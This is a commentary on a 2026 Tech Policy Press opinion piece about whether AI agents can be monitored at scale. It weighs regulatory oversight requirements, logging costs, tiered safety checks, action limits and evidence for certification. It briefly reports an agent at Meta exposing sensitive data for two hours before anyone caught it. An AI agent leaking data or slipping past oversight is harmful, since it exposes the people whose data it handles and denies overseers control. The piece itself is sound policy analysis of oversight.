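In the Tech Policy Press opinion article *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that companies lack the monitoring that regulators and safety experts assume they have. They cite the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which calls for monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs.

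This is weak evidence about what regulators assume. A law can require effective oversight before anyone has a good way to provide it, perhaps to make companies develop one. Srikumar and Nguyen make a better case that monitoring is immature. They report that an agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, and that detailed logs are expensive to keep and often spread across several companies. The 29.3% false-alarm rate in the AgentDojo test also suggests that some methods aren't ready to block actions automatically. But the article gives no figures on how many companies monitor their agents, or how well.

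The extra computing needed for safety checks can also fall quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut it from 23% to about 1% for one set of checks by checking everything lightly and examining only suspicious cases in detail. They recommend a similar approach for agents, with the heaviest monitoring where mistakes would do the most harm.

The claim is less convincing for action limits. Counting calls takes almost no computation, and several widely used frameworks already include limits. Srikumar and Nguyen also say that constraints on agents work only for failures that someone has predicted, but a working action limit can stop an endless loop whatever caused it. A regulator may be unable to tell from outside whether a configured limit works.

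Ferrando points out that safety standards for cars and aircraft require structured evidence, and argues that certification will have to accept evidence collected while a system runs. For an action limit, a company could provide dated proof-test results, comparisons of the limit's action count with independent records, and a list of every permit used to raise or disable the limit.
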